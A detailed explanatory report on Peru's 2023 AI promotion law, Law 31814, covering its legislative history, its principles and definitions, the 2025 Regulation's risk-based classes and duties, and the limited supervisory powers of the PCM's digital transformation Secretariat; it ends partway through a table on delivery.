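# Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 on promoting artificial intelligence, and the Secretariat that administers it

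## How Peru came to pass an AI law in 2023

Law 31814 promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for Peru's economic and social development. Congress passed it on 25 May 2023, and the official gazette, *El Peruano*, published it on 5 July. The official text, the Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), consists of six principles, five articles and a closing provision that gave the executive ninety working days to write detailed rules. The law makes the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (PCM), the prime minister's office, the national authority on AI. The PCM acts through its Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (the Secretariat).

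The law began as a bill of ten articles. Congress removed a provision for a national computing centre, an article on a national AI strategy and another on an innovation centre. One of the law's six principles changed after the floor debate closed, just before the vote.

### The offices and plans that already existed

Peru handles some tasks that cut across ministries through cross-government systems, each with a governing body (*ente rector*) that sets policy and rules for the rest of the system. In 2020 the executive created one for digital policy, the National Digital Transformation System, through Emergency Decree 006-2020. An emergency decree has the force of law but needs no prior vote in Congress. The system brings together public bodies, firms, universities, civil society groups and citizens. It covers areas including digital government, connectivity, education and digital trust, but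 each sector of government keeps its own powers.

The Secretariat governs this system. Vertiz Guido (2022), in *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR*, an opinion from the legal office of Peru's national science and technology council, CONCYTEC, noted that the PCM's internal rules of 2021 already made the Secretariat a technical-normative authority. Such an authority issues technical rules and guidance and oversees how others follow them. The Secretariat therefore had this role in digital policy two years before Congress added AI by name. A second decree of 2020, on digital trust, gave it digital security but left personal data to the Ministry of Justice and consumer protection to the competition agency Indecopi.

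In 2021, Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM set out the rules for Emergency Decree 006-2020. It created a Centre for Digital Innovation and Artificial Intelligence under the Secretariat and provided for a National Observatory of Digital Citizenship. The Secretariat had also produced a first draft of a national AI strategy. *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022), a letter from the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, says the bill's explanatory memorandum was taken almost entirely from that draft.

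### Bill 2775

José Cueto, a member of Congress for the conservative party Renovación Popular, authored Bill 2775/2022-CR (numbered 2775/2021-CR in some documents). The bill went to two committees on 23 August 2022. Diana Gonzales, of the party Avanza País, chaired the lead committee, which dealt with decentralization, regional and local government, and the modernization of the state. The other was the committee on science, innovation and technology. The Congreso de la República's *Agenda Comisión de Ciencia, Innovación y Tecnología* (2022) schedules Cueto to present the bill there on 8 November.

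CONCYTEC's policy directorate reviewed the bill article by article. *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR* (Bernal Perez, 2022) reproduces the bill, much of which is recognisable in the law, except for Articles 7, 8 and 9. Article 7 would have had the Secretariat promote the design of a national AI strategy through committees of experts. Article 8 would have had the existing innovation centre work with regional and local governments to spread knowledge and use of AI in all regions. Article 9 declared a national high-performance computing centre to be of national interest and public necessity. The Secretariat would run the centre, which would process data for the country, universities and industry, and give advanced training.

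| Bill 2775, August 2022 | Law 31814, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Art. 2: six principles "of the digital transformation process" | Preliminary title: six principles for AI, the first of them new |
| Art. 3: three definitions | Art. 3: four definitions |
| Art. 4: declaration of national interest | Art. 2: the same, with digital security added |
| Arts. 5 and 6: the Secretariat as national authority, with six functions | Art. 4: the same role and six tasks, reworded |
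| Art. 7: design of a national AI strategy | No separate article |
| Art. 8: role of the innovation centre | Gone |
| Art. 9: national computing centre | Gone |
| Art. 10: yearly report on AI and emerging technologies | Art. 5: yearly report on the digital transformation policy and the AI strategy |
| Final provisions: publicity through the Observatory; rules within 90 working days | Only the 90-day provision |

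### CONCYTEC's objections

The committees asked for comments on the bill in September 2022. Gonzales Delgado (2022), in *Oficio N° 0155-2022-2023/CDRGLMGE-CR*, asked the prime minister on the 9th, and her committee wrote to CONCYTEC the same day. The three CONCYTEC offices that replied each wanted something different from the bill, but none opposed it as a whole.

The legal office objected on constitutional grounds to article 9, which covered a computing centre. Congress uses a declaration of national interest to mark an aim as a priority, usually without money or enforceable duties. Vertiz Guido relied on a 2013 Ministry of Justice opinion that separates "qualitative" declarations, under which the state works toward a better quality of life, from "quantitative" ones, which require the state to move budget money to carry them out. The legal office had no objection to declaring AI a national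 interest, because that was qualitative. But a computing centre would need a budget transfer to the Secretariat, and article 79 of the Constitution bars members of Congress from proposing new public spending outside Congress's own budget. The office therefore concluded that article 9 was not viable. The published law includes neither the centre nor any money, as one would expect if the committees accepted this argument, but the chair gave no reason for the omission in the closing floor speech.

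The policy directorate was concerned that the bill overlapped with CONCYTEC's role. CONCYTEC governs the national system for science, technology and innovation, and the bill put the Secretariat in charge of promoting both AI and "emerging technologies", which include robotics and nanotechnology. Bernal Perez proposed that the Secretariat promote emerging technologies "in coordination" with the science bodies. The directorate also wanted a CONCYTEC representative on the committees drafting the AI strategy. Congress adopted neither proposal, and article 4 of the law gives the Secretariat both fields without mentioning CONCYTEC.

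CONCYTEC's directorate for evaluation and knowledge management gave the bill a favourable opinion, with some requests. Córdova Yamauchi (2022), in *Opinión a propuesta de Ley*, endorsed a report's requests to link the bill's public data infrastructure to the state's open-data strategy and to coordinate with the data protection authority. In a note in the same file, staff also proposed a national AI programme with an annual budget and yearly calls for research projects in health, agriculture, communications and security. The law does not include any of these requests or proposals.

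### Hiperderecho's case for rejecting the bill

Hiperderecho asked the lead committee to vote the bill down. Its letter is dated 25 January 2022, which looks like a mistake for 2023, since Congress didn't send the bill to committee until August 2022 and the lead committee asked for opinions that September.

Hiperderecho supported promoting new technology in general, but complained that the bill addressed no specific public problem. It said the bill also ignored specific problems that AI raises: errors at scale, biased data, and automated decisions about public services or jobs. In its letter, the group objected in particular to the claim that AI would "improve" justice, policing and national defence, where a wrong output can label someone a criminal. It also found that the bill had not taken into account the ten principles in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which include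 non-discrimination and human oversight.

Much of the letter is about how the bill duplicated existing rules and work. Articles 5 and 6 gave the Secretariat a role it already had, since it governed digital policy. Article 7 ordered work on an AI strategy that already existed in draft. The innovation centre in article 8 also existed on paper, and members of Congress could use their constitutional power to ask the executive about its progress. Several of the bill's principles were copied, with changes, from Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM. The decree has the state, firms and civil society taking part in internet governance "on an equal footing", but the bill dropped those words. It also dropped the promotion of digital government from the principle on the digital society.

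The explanatory memorandum listed as a success an AI strategy that police in Durham, England, had adopted in 2018. Hiperderecho replied that the system's high levels of bias were widely documented, that local civil society groups had reported the harm, and that the project had soon stopped. Because the memorandum is not part of the law, this criticism applies more to the drafters' research than to any article. It supports the group's wider charge that the drafters had not looked at how such systems fail.

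Congress passed the law anyway, but the final text meets several of the objections. It drops the articles on the strategy and the innovation centre, and it replaces the bill's principles of digital transformation with principles for AI. Article 1 adds respect for human rights to the law's purpose. Congress did not make other changes Hiperderecho wanted. It kept justice, policing and defence in the declaration of national interest, did not restore the words "on an equal footing", and kept the article on the Secretariat. It is hard to tell whether the letter caused any of the changes, although CONCYTEC had asked for a say in the strategy and the innovation centre, not for their removal.

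### The committee reports and the business lobby

Both CONCYTEC and Hiperderecho had urged the committees to hear from the Secretariat. Its head, Marushka Chocobar, appeared before the Science Committee when the committee considered its draft report. According to the Congreso de la República's press note of 7 March 2023, *Aprobación de los Proyectos de Ley como la Inteligencia Artificial*, the Secretariat backed the draft and promised to report regularly on the progress of AI. The note mentions no request for changes, which is unsurprising, since the bill confirmed the Secretariat's authority and explicitly extended it to AI. The committee's report was unanimous and came with a substitute text, a rewritten bill proposed in place of the original. Congress published it on 20 March.

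The business association ComexPerú wrote to Congress in November 2022 and again the day after that publication. In its second letter, *Carta Nº 69-2023/GG/COMEXPERU* (2023), it asked Gonzales's committee to adopt the definition of AI used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also asked the committee to remove the principle of "supervised security", under which the state would give priority to the security of data in public and public-private operations. ComexPerú called the principle vague because the bill did not specify how the state would apply it, and said firms could face legal uncertainty or interference with their freedom to do business. It wanted standards based on risk, arguing that AI covers too many technologies for one rule. It also asked for principles on talent, open data and flexible rules for business, for a "cloud first" policy, and for a clearer account of the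 computing centre, whose work might overlap with that of two centres the Secretariat already had.

Gonzales's committee approved its own report by majority, again with a substitute text, and Congress published the report on 19 May. The committee's version still included "supervised security", according to the Congreso de la República's press note *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023).

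### The last changes and the vote

Four days later, on 23 May, the party spokespersons waived the normal publication period for the report and put the bill on the agenda. The full Congress debated it on 25 May. After the debate, the lead committee presented its final changes. The Congreso de la República's *Texto sustitutorio* contains these changes and the chair's speech.

The committee replaced the principle of "supervised security" with "risk-based security standards". Cueto, who wrote the bill, proposed the change, and ComexPerú had asked for it two months earlier. The chair said it would let later regulation fit the nature of each technology and the setting of its use. The committee also rewrote the definition of AI and added a definition of an AI-based system, both along OECD lines. It specified in article 4 that the Secretariat acts as governing body of the National Digital Transformation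 System and as technical-normative authority. The speech described the law as a first step that would not cover the whole subject.

Congress approved the bill by 104 votes to 0, with 2 abstentions. Peruvian bills normally need a second vote on a later day, but members voted 102 to 0, with 2 abstentions, to skip it. These figures come from the record of the sitting, the Congreso de la República's *Temas tratados en la 12C.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2023). The committee's press note of the following day is inconsistent, since it reports the 104 votes for the bill but describes the floor debate as still to come.

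The margin was ordinary for that sitting, so it is not good evidence of a strong mandate for AI policy. The same day, Congress approved a geopark at the Quelccaya glacier by 107 to 0 and a bill on the role of municipalities in consumer protection by 109 to 0. The contested votes were on other matters, such as declaring Mexico's president persona non grata. The AI bill was one of many that nobody wanted to oppose, and it passed six days after the lead committee's report was published.

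The leaders of Congress signed the text on 13 June. President Dina Boluarte and her prime minister, Luis Alberto Otárola, promulgated it on 4 July. *El Peruano* published it the next day, and it took effect on 6 July.

### The computing centre in the law firm's memo

*Congreso de la República aprueba ley* (2023), a client memo from the Lima law firm Payet Rey Cauvi Pérez (PRCP), lists the national computing centre among the things Congress approved on 25 May. This does not match the published law.

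The firm was most likely working from two versions of the bill. The definitions in its memo match the floor text, including what looks like a scanning error, "nanotecnoiogía" for *nanotecnología*. But the floor text printed only the passages that changed, with dots for the rest, and the firm seems to have filled the gaps from an older draft. In the memo, the yearly report to Congress covers progress in AI and emerging digital technologies, which is the original bill's wording. The lead committee's press note describes a later version in which the report already covered the digital transformation policy and the AI strategy, as it does in the law. The older draft may well have been the Science Committee's substitute text of March, because the memo quotes a description of the centre, "as a specialised public institution", that is missing from article 9 of the original bill.

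PRCP issued another memo, *Se aprueba ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), on the day the law was published. It no longer mentions the computing centre, and it gives the yearly report requirement in its final wording. However, it still quotes the declaration of national interest without "digital security", which the published article includes, and still misspells "nanotecnología" as "nanotecnoiogía".

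## What the law says and what it requires

Almost every concrete duty in Law 31814 falls on the state. The rest consists of aims and definitions, and only one sentence, on privacy, resembles an order to private companies. Companies got detailed duties two years later, when the executive approved the rules for applying the law (the 2025 Regulation).

### Purpose and national interest

Under article 1, the law's purpose is to promote the use of AI as part of Peru's digital transformation in order to foster economic and social development. The article gives priority to people and respect for human rights. It also refers to a safe environment that "guarantees" the ethical, sustainable, transparent, replicable and responsible use of AI, but doesn't specify who must provide that guarantee. The article may still help a judge or official choose between two readings of the law.

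Article 2 declares it to be in the national interest to promote digital talent in the use of new technologies, and to develop and use AI to improve public services, education, health, justice, policing, digital security, the economy, inclusion, social programmes, national security and defence, and every other economic and social activity in the country. Like most such declarations, the article sets no budget, deadline or penalty.

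It also treats all these fields alike, although a bad recommendation does very different harm in a classroom than in a criminal court. The PCM's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), which contains the 2025 Regulation, sets different rules for different fields. It bans some uses in policing and attaches conditions to many in health and education. It exempts national security and defence, provided that the systems used there respect five principles, including non-discrimination and accountability.

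### The six principles

The law's preliminary title lists six principles for developing and using AI. The first three begin with *se promueve* ("is promoted"), which does not specify who should do the promoting.

The principle of risk-based security standards is a single sentence promoting a risk-based approach to the use and development of AI. Despite its title, it contains no standards, and the law does not define risk or set risk levels. The principle encourages this approach rather than requires it, and in practice it is directed at whoever writes the later rules.

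The principle of plurality of participants is also an encouragement rather than a requirement. It promotes the participation of individuals, companies and organisations in debate about how to regulate AI. It applies most naturally to the state, which runs that debate, but it gives nobody a right to be consulted and sets no minimum period for comments.

The principles of internet governance and digital society set no requirements for developers or users of AI. Both seem to be left over from the original bill's principles of digital transformation. The first promotes the rules, procedures and programmes through which the state, private institutions and civil society, each in its own role, shape the internet, and it does not mention AI. The second promotes knowledge gained through digital technology, along with connectivity, digital identity, education and trust, among other things. It covers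 AI only as one of the "emerging technologies" that should serve citizens' well-being.

The fifth principle, ethical development for responsible AI, states that ethics is the basis for identifying precisely who is responsible for what when people use AI systems. It does not require or encourage any action, and the law leaves it to others to identify those responsibilities.

Only the privacy principle is phrased as a prohibition. AI "must not" violate people's privacy, and it "must" act safely to have a positive impact on citizens. Both requirements are addressed to AI itself, which cannot owe a legal duty. A court would have to read them as applying to the people who build or run a system, and the law does not specify which of them. Someone whose data a company misused would do better to rely on Peru's data protection law, which has penalties. The 2025 Regulation also leaves breaches of data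 protection rules to that law.

### What a promotional law leaves out

The law sets few duties that can be checked, and all of them fall on public bodies. The Secretariat must report to Congress every year on the digital transformation policy and the AI strategy. If it identifies a breach of national cybersecurity or a serious threat to it, it must immediately inform Congress's intelligence committee. The executive had to approve the detailed rules within ninety working days, but took more than two years. Article 4 also has the Secretariat promote six things, such as training and data infrastructure, but sets no targets for them.

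The law has no article on scope, so it leaves open whether it covers a foreign company that sells an AI product in Peru. It places no duties on developers, sellers or business users of AI. It gives people harmed by automated decisions no right to an explanation, an appeal or compensation, and it contains no penalties.

Two later bills propose ways to fill these gaps. In *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, a November 2025 bill from the party Somos Perú, Medina Hermosilla pointed out that the law never specified its scope. The bill would add an article covering private firms that are based in Peru or offer products there. It would also guarantee due process to people affected by automated decisions, hold firms and public bodies responsible for harm to consumers, and create a compulsory register of high-risk systems.

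Medina Hermosilla went further and argued that the 2025 Regulation also fails to reach private developers and implementers. That seems to conflict with the Regulation's text, which has a chapter of duties for the private sector and a timetable for private firms. A narrower problem is that its scope article covers private organisations "that make up" the National Digital Transformation System, but neither the law nor the Regulation explains how to tell whether a particular firm, especially a foreign one, belongs to that system.

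*Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza* (Jiménez Heredia, February 2026), a bill from the party Fuerza Popular, focuses on remedies. People would have the right to know when AI had made or assisted a decision that significantly affected them, to have that decision explained, and to have a competent human review it. High-risk systems would need an impact assessment and audits, and authorities could penalise breaches of the law. The lead committee was still gathering opinions in May 2026, when it wrote to the economy minister about the bill (Congreso de la República, 2026).

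### Defining AI

Bill 2775 defined AI as an emerging technology, based on algorithms, that can automate tasks, solve problems, predict situations or behaviour, and improve systems and services "in favour of people". Hiperderecho objected to the last phrase, arguing that it made benefit to people an intrinsic feature of AI, when AI is a tool that can also harm human rights. Such a definition hides the harmful cases, or implies that a system that hurts people isn't AI.

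ComexPerú objected instead that the definition did not reflect how AI works. The association proposed a long OECD text describing a machine-based system that perceives its environment, turns those perceptions into models, and uses the models to produce options. A staff note in the file of Córdova Yamauchi suggested adding descriptions of eight research areas, from speech processing to medical devices, to the definitions. Part of the note resembles a university prospectus and describes what "students will learn".

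Congress chose shorter wording from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI for the law's definitions. In the closing floor speech, published by the Congreso de la República, the chair said that the definition of AI came from that recommendation and was distinct from the definition of an AI-based system. The definition of a system follows the recommendation's own definition, while the definition of AI comes from a passage in the preamble listing benefits that AI could bring.

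| Text | Artificial intelligence | AI-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Bill 2775 (2022) | Emerging technology based on algorithms that automates, solves, predicts and improves services in favour of people | Not defined |
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Not defined; the preamble lists potential benefits | Machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
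| Law 31814 (2023) | General-purpose emerging technology with the potential to improve well-being, productivity and innovation, and to help with global challenges | "Electronic-mechanical" system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| 2025 Regulation | Scientific discipline concerned with researching and developing AI-based systems | Machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives |

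The law's wording only partly answers Hiperderecho's objection. A technology with the "potential to improve" well-being may also do harm, so a biased policing tool still counts as AI. But the definition mentions only benefits, and Congress left out the next paragraph of the OECD preamble, which warns about inequality, human rights and privacy. The definition is also poor because it is too general. The bill at least mentioned algorithms and tasks, but the law describes a general-purpose technology that could raise productivity and well-being, which would have fitted the early internet just as well.

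The definition of an AI-based system is less open to the objection, because it describes what a system does without praising it. Unfortunately, it replaces the OECD's "machine-based" with "electronic-mechanical", which suggests moving parts, although most AI is software. The 2025 Regulation returns to "machine-based".

The law's definition of an AI-based system lists three kinds of output: predictions, recommendations and decisions. This does not clearly cover text generators such as chatbots. One can argue that a chatbot qualifies because it works by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it also makes a recommendation when it advises someone which loan to take. But a poem written at a user's request is none of the three in the ordinary sense of the words, so on a strict reading the same program could be an AI-based system for some requests and not for others. The Regulation resolves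 this by adding "content" to the list. Its wording closely follows the definition that the OECD revised in November 2023, four months after Peru published the law.

Under the law alone, whether something counted as an "AI-based system" would have made no practical difference. Article 3 defines that term and three others, but the law never uses the exact term again. It also never reuses "algorithm", which it defines broadly enough to cover a recipe. The definitions took practical effect only when the Regulation attached duties to them.

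### From one sentence on risk to three classes

Articles 22 to 24 of the 2025 Regulation implement the law's sentence about a risk-based approach by dividing uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and acceptable. Because the categories apply to uses, the same face-recognition software can be lawful for unlocking an account and unlawful for sorting people in a public square.

Article 22 describes a prohibited use (*uso indebido*) as one with an irreversible, significant and negative effect on fundamental rights or well-being. Article 23 then lists six:

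- deceiving or manipulating people so as to undermine their ability to decide for themselves
- giving a system the autonomous capacity to kill in civilian settings
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or affects fundamental rights disproportionately
- inferring traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, or rating people in ways that lead to discrimination
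- real-time biometric identification to categorise people in public spaces
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits

The ban on real-time biometric identification has wide exceptions. It allows checks that only confirm a person's digital identity, and preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, including murder, kidnapping, extortion, illegal mining, and offences against public administration. Police may also use AI to help a human assess whether someone took part in an existing crime, if the system relies on verifiable facts and has safeguards against discrimination.

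High-risk uses of AI threaten life, dignity, freedom, safety or other fundamental rights, but the Regulation allows them under conditions. Article 24's list includes managing critical national assets, such as those used for energy and water services. It also includes hiring and firing, access to social programmes and health care, medical diagnosis, many assessments of schoolchildren, and credit assessment. The article also covers any other use that threatens these rights and is either very likely to cause discrimination or stigma or very hard for humans to supervise.

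Every use outside articles 23 and 24 counts as an acceptable risk. The list of prohibited uses is therefore closed, but the final clause of article 24 leaves the high-risk list open. A developer or implementer (the person or body that puts a system into use) can ask the Secretariat which class a use belongs to but doesn't have to, so in most cases firms classify their own uses. Acceptable uses must still comply with the law and the Regulation, which adds ten principles to the law's six. The ten include non-discrimination, human oversight and transparency, three principles from UNESCO's recommendation that Hiperderecho had listed as missing from the bill.

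### A bank's credit-scoring model

A private bank might use a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan, and approve or refuse them on that basis. The model makes predictions for an objective the bank has set, so it is an AI-based system under the law if one ignores the word "electronic-mechanical" in the definition.

Under the law alone, the bank had almost no duties to applicants. The risk principle did not specify what the bank had to do. The bank did not have to tell applicants about the model, keep records of how it worked, or let an employee overrule the model. The privacy principle applied in some form but carried no penalty, and the bank already had to follow data protection law.

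The main part of the Regulation took effect in January 2026, ninety working days after publication, and made credit assessment a high-risk use. That category does not cover a separate model that the bank runs to detect financial fraud. The bank's specific duties began on 10 September 2026. Two columns in the business newspaper *Gestión* notified companies of that date a few days beforehand: *Tablero digital 2026* (Montezuma, 2026) and *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA* (Morales Cáceres, 2026).

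The bank must now tell users in advance, clearly and simply, what the system is for, what its main functions are and what kind of decisions it can make, though it can still protect its trade secrets. The Regulation defines a user as a person who interacts with a system "actively or passively" to get a result, which probably includes a loan applicant who never sees the model. The labelling rules support this reading because they exempt internal processes that do not directly affect people's rights or services, an exemption that would make little sense if only bank staff were to receive the notice.

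An applicant who is refused a loan may also be entitled to an explanation of the main criteria and factors behind the result, but only if the system "makes decisions" that affect human rights. A bank could argue that a loan is a commercial matter rather than a human rights one, or that the model only advises a loan officer. An applicant who suspects discrimination would have a good reply to the first argument, but the second is harder to answer because the text refers to decisions, not advice.

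The bank must keep an up-to-date record of how the system works, its data sources, the logic of the algorithm, and its expected social and ethical effects. It also needs policies on security, privacy and accountability, and must educate its staff about the risks of AI.

Finally, the bank must provide human oversight, because its decisions can significantly affect people's finances. The staff responsible need enough training not to be swayed by the model's output, and the power to stop, correct or override it. This duty concerns how the bank organises its work and doesn't give a refused applicant the right to have a person look at the case again, a right that Jiménez Heredia's bill would add.

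An impact assessment looks for bias and threats to fundamental rights before the system goes into use. It is voluntary for a private bank, but a bank that carries one out must document the findings and any corrections, and keep the documents for at least three years. The Secretariat is to promote recognition for firms that do this, though a firm that skips the assessment avoids creating a file that a court could later ask for. Public bodies must assess every high-risk system before developing or deploying it. They must also audit a system's security before it starts and throughout its operation, and publish the source code of publicly funded systems.

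### The timetable

The Regulation phases in the notice rules and the specific duties of public bodies and firms, but the bans in article 23 have applied since January 2026.

| Deadline | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Executive, Congress, courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer, state-owned companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
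| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2029 | None | All other uses |
| Optional | Municipalities of types D to G | None |

A state-owned bank seems to have until September 2027, a year longer than its private competitors, although its impact assessment will then be compulsory. A small private lender also has until 2027. Private deadlines depend on the sector in which the AI is used, which is not always obvious. If a private bank uses AI to screen job applicants, that could count as finance, with a 2026 deadline, or as labour, with a 2027 deadline.

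The timetable partly addresses an objection to an earlier draft. The international digital rights group Access Now, together with Hiperderecho (2024), had complained that the draft set no deadlines for adapting AI systems already in use. The final text sets dates for organisations but still makes no separate provision for older systems. This matters most in the public sector, where bodies must complete an impact assessment before developing or deploying a system. It is therefore unclear whether a public body that has run the same system for years has to assess it at all.

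## What the Secretariat can and cannot do

The 2025 Regulation lets the Secretariat issue binding opinions on how to interpret Peru's AI rules. This is its strongest power, and Law 31814 does not mention it. The law gave the Secretariat a broad role and a list of things to promote. Neither the law nor the Regulation lets it fine a company or order anyone to switch off a system.

### The role in article 4

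Article 4 makes the PCM, acting through the Secretariat, responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising "the use and the promotion of the development" of AI and other emerging technologies. Read literally, the phrase covers people's use of AI and the state's promotion of its development, but not the development itself. Congress probably didn't intend to leave development out, and the Regulation has the Secretariat monitor it as well.

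The article gives the Secretariat the task of supervising but none of a regulator's usual tools, such as inspections, orders or fines. The executive could not add fines later just by amending the Regulation. Under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, only a norm with the rank of law can give a public body the power to punish, and the Regulation ranks below that.

The second half of article 4 lists six things that the Secretariat must "promote and drive", as the Congreso de la República's text puts it:

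- the development and adoption of AI as a tool for the country's development and well-being
- the training of professionals who can develop and use it
- digital infrastructure
- a data infrastructure that makes good-quality, reusable public data available
- the adoption of ethical guidelines
- collaboration on AI within Peru and abroad

Even on ethics, the Secretariat's duty is only to encourage people to adopt guidelines. The law does not specify who writes them or whether anyone has to follow them.

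The Secretariat reads the article in much the same way. In *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR*, an opinion from the PCM's legal office, Peñares Flores (2026) quotes a report in which the Secretariat's policy staff argued against a bill that would have added three adjectives to the item on collaboration. The staff described the law as a model for promoting AI gradually and in line with ethical principles, and wrote that the current rules let the Secretariat lead "adaptively" as the technology changes. Broad wording gives the office this freedom, but it also makes it harder for Congress to show that the office has failed at anything.

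### Reports to Congress

The duties in article 5 are easier to check. The law requires a yearly report but sets no deadline and names no committee to receive it. Under the Regulation, the report goes to Congress's science committee by the last working day of March. The report must cover AI services as well as the digital transformation policy and the AI strategy.

The law requires this report to describe progress in carrying out the National AI Strategy. For almost three years there was little to describe, because until the spring of 2026 Peru had only the Secretariat's early draft of the strategy. The OECD's database of AI policies lists that draft as a working document in its entry *National AI Strategy*.

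The Secretariat must warn the intelligence committee of serious cybersecurity threats, whether or not they involve AI. It is well placed to notice them because one of its departments runs the National Digital Security Centre. The law does not define "serious", and the Regulation does not cover the subject.

### Drafting the Regulation

The executive's deadline of ninety working days to approve the rules passed in November 2023. The PCM published a first draft on 2 May 2024. LPDerecho's *Proyecto reglamento Inteligencia artificial* (2024), a copy of the draft on a legal news site, lists the draft's aims as safe and ethical use, stronger institutions for governing AI, and wider use of AI systems. The final Regulation has a section on governance but does not list stronger institutions among its aims.

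The draft could affect other agencies' work. In *Informe Nro 00102-DPRC-2024* (2024), the telecommunications regulator, Osiptel, examined the provisions that touched on its own functions. The executive held a second consultation from 25 November to 6 December 2024, giving people ten working days to comment.

The draft also needed a regulatory impact analysis, a study of a rule's likely effects before the government approves it. A multi-ministry commission on regulatory quality validated the analysis and gave a favourable opinion. It acted under rules issued in 2025, so its review came after the second consultation. The government published the Regulation on 9 September 2025, almost 22 months after the deadline.

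The decree's recitals, in the text from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, list these steps but give no reason for the delay. The steps explain only part of the delay. More than five months passed between the deadline and the first draft, almost seven between the start of the first consultation and the start of the second, and nine more before publication. The second consultation suggests that the Secretariat had reworked the draft, and the impact analysis probably took up some of 2025. Ninety working days was short for a decree that needed consultation, an impact analysis and the signatures of the prime minister and three other ministers. The law set no consequence for missing the deadline.

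### Powers under the Regulation

The Regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), an alert from the Lima law firm Osterling. The Regulation gives the Secretariat several powers that the law only implies.

| Power | What the Secretariat can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (art. 8) | Approve guidelines, standards and other supplementary rules on AI | Cannot create fines |
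| Binding opinions (art. 8) | Decide the scope and meaning of AI rules | No deadline, and no statement of who is bound |
| Classification (arts. 23 and 24) | Answer a developer or implementer who asks whether a use is prohibited or high-risk | Asking is optional |
| Monitoring (art. 35) | Request information, and send recommendations or technical alerts | No penalty for ignoring them |
| Public alerts (art. 36) | Receive reports of prohibited uses or broken duties through an online channel | Other agencies must act on them |

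The Regulation describes opinions on the meaning of AI rules as binding, but it does not use that word for answers about how to classify a particular system. A firm that disagrees with such an answer can presumably go ahead at its own risk. A firm that the Secretariat has told its use is acceptable has no protection under the Regulation if a court or another agency later disagrees, so the answer is less useful to a cautious firm than it first appears.

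The Secretariat also manages a "sandbox", a controlled setting where developers can test AI systems under relaxed rules or with exemptions from some rules. It has to work out these exemptions with the public bodies responsible for each field, so it can't waive a health or banking rule by itself. It can also offer public cloud computing to researchers, students and public bodies, and it trains officials when their institutions ask.

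### Referring breaches to other agencies

The Secretariat must refer any breach it finds to another authority. It reports public officials to the Comptroller General, the state's auditor, if they fail to carry out the Regulation. If a case involves personal data, intellectual property or other fundamental rights, it informs the authority responsible. People who think an AI system has harmed them can complain directly to Indecopi, to the data protection authority or to the police cybercrime division.

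Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025) calls this arrangement "shared supervision" and includes Osiptel among the participants. The Regulation doesn't name Osiptel, although it allows for other agencies. "Shared" may also overstate the other agencies' role, because the Regulation gives them no power to punish breaches of the AI rules as such. They can act only where a case also falls under laws they already enforce.

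The private bank with a credit-scoring model shows where this leaves a gap. If a rejected applicant reports that the bank never told her about the model, the Secretariat can ask the bank for information and recommend that it start notifying people. If the bank refuses, Indecopi might treat the missing notice as a failure to inform consumers. If the bank also misused her data, the data protection authority could fine it. But if the only breach is that the bank kept no record of how the model works, it is hard to name an agency that could punish it. A public body that broke the equivalent rules would face a clearer risk, because the Comptroller General could pursue the officials responsible.

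Money also limits the Secretariat. Article 2 of the decree requires every institution involved to pay for its part from its existing budget, with no extra money from the Treasury. The Secretariat must therefore monitor risky uses, answer queries, run the alert channel and the sandbox, and write several sets of guidelines without new funding. Most of these duties have no minimum level of service, so if funds run short, the Secretariat can answer queries slowly or monitor few systems without clearly breaking the Regulation.

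### Promoting and supervising AI in one office

Because the Secretariat must promote the use of AI, it has a reason to oversee it leniently. If it classifies a popular use as prohibited or passes many complaints to other agencies, adoption may slow, and the government may count that as the Secretariat's failure. The Secretariat is also part of the prime minister's office, so it lacks the independence that might help it resist such pressure.

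The conflict is sharpest over the state's own AI systems. Under the Regulation, the Secretariat runs the National Centre for Digital Innovation and AI, which helps public bodies design and train them. The Secretariat must also monitor the high-risk ones, including some that its own staff may have helped build.

The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Catálogo de aplicaciones con inteligencia artificial en el Estado peruano*, which the Secretariat compiled in 2025, lists one system that may need this scrutiny. The Ministry of Education has used it since March 2023 to predict pupils' performance so that schools can step in early. Assessing pupils' learning is a high-risk use unless the system supplements a teacher's judgement rather than replacing it. Because the Secretariat wants to promote successful public uses of AI, it will be tempted to accept the ministry's word that a teacher always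 decides.

There is still a good case for a single coordinator. A hospital, a bank and a police station can all use the same kind of software, and without a common reading of the rules, each regulator might define "high-risk" differently. With limited public money, few agencies can afford their own AI specialists. The Secretariat already sets rules on digital security and government data, which AI systems depend on, so a separate AI regulator would have to coordinate with it anyway.

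On balance, the combined role is defensible for private firms, because the agencies that can fine them are outside the Secretariat and accept complaints directly. It is harder to defend for public systems because, although the Comptroller General can hold officials to account, checking whether a model treats pupils fairly differs from an ordinary audit. An outside review of the systems that the innovation centre helps to build would deal with most of the problem without splitting the Secretariat in two.

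### Delivery so far

The Regulation required the Secretariat and the PCM to produce several documents. They finished the two national strategies on time, but it is much less clear whether they did the same with the detailed guidance.

| Item | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Governance Strategy | September 2026 | Approved earlier in 2026 |
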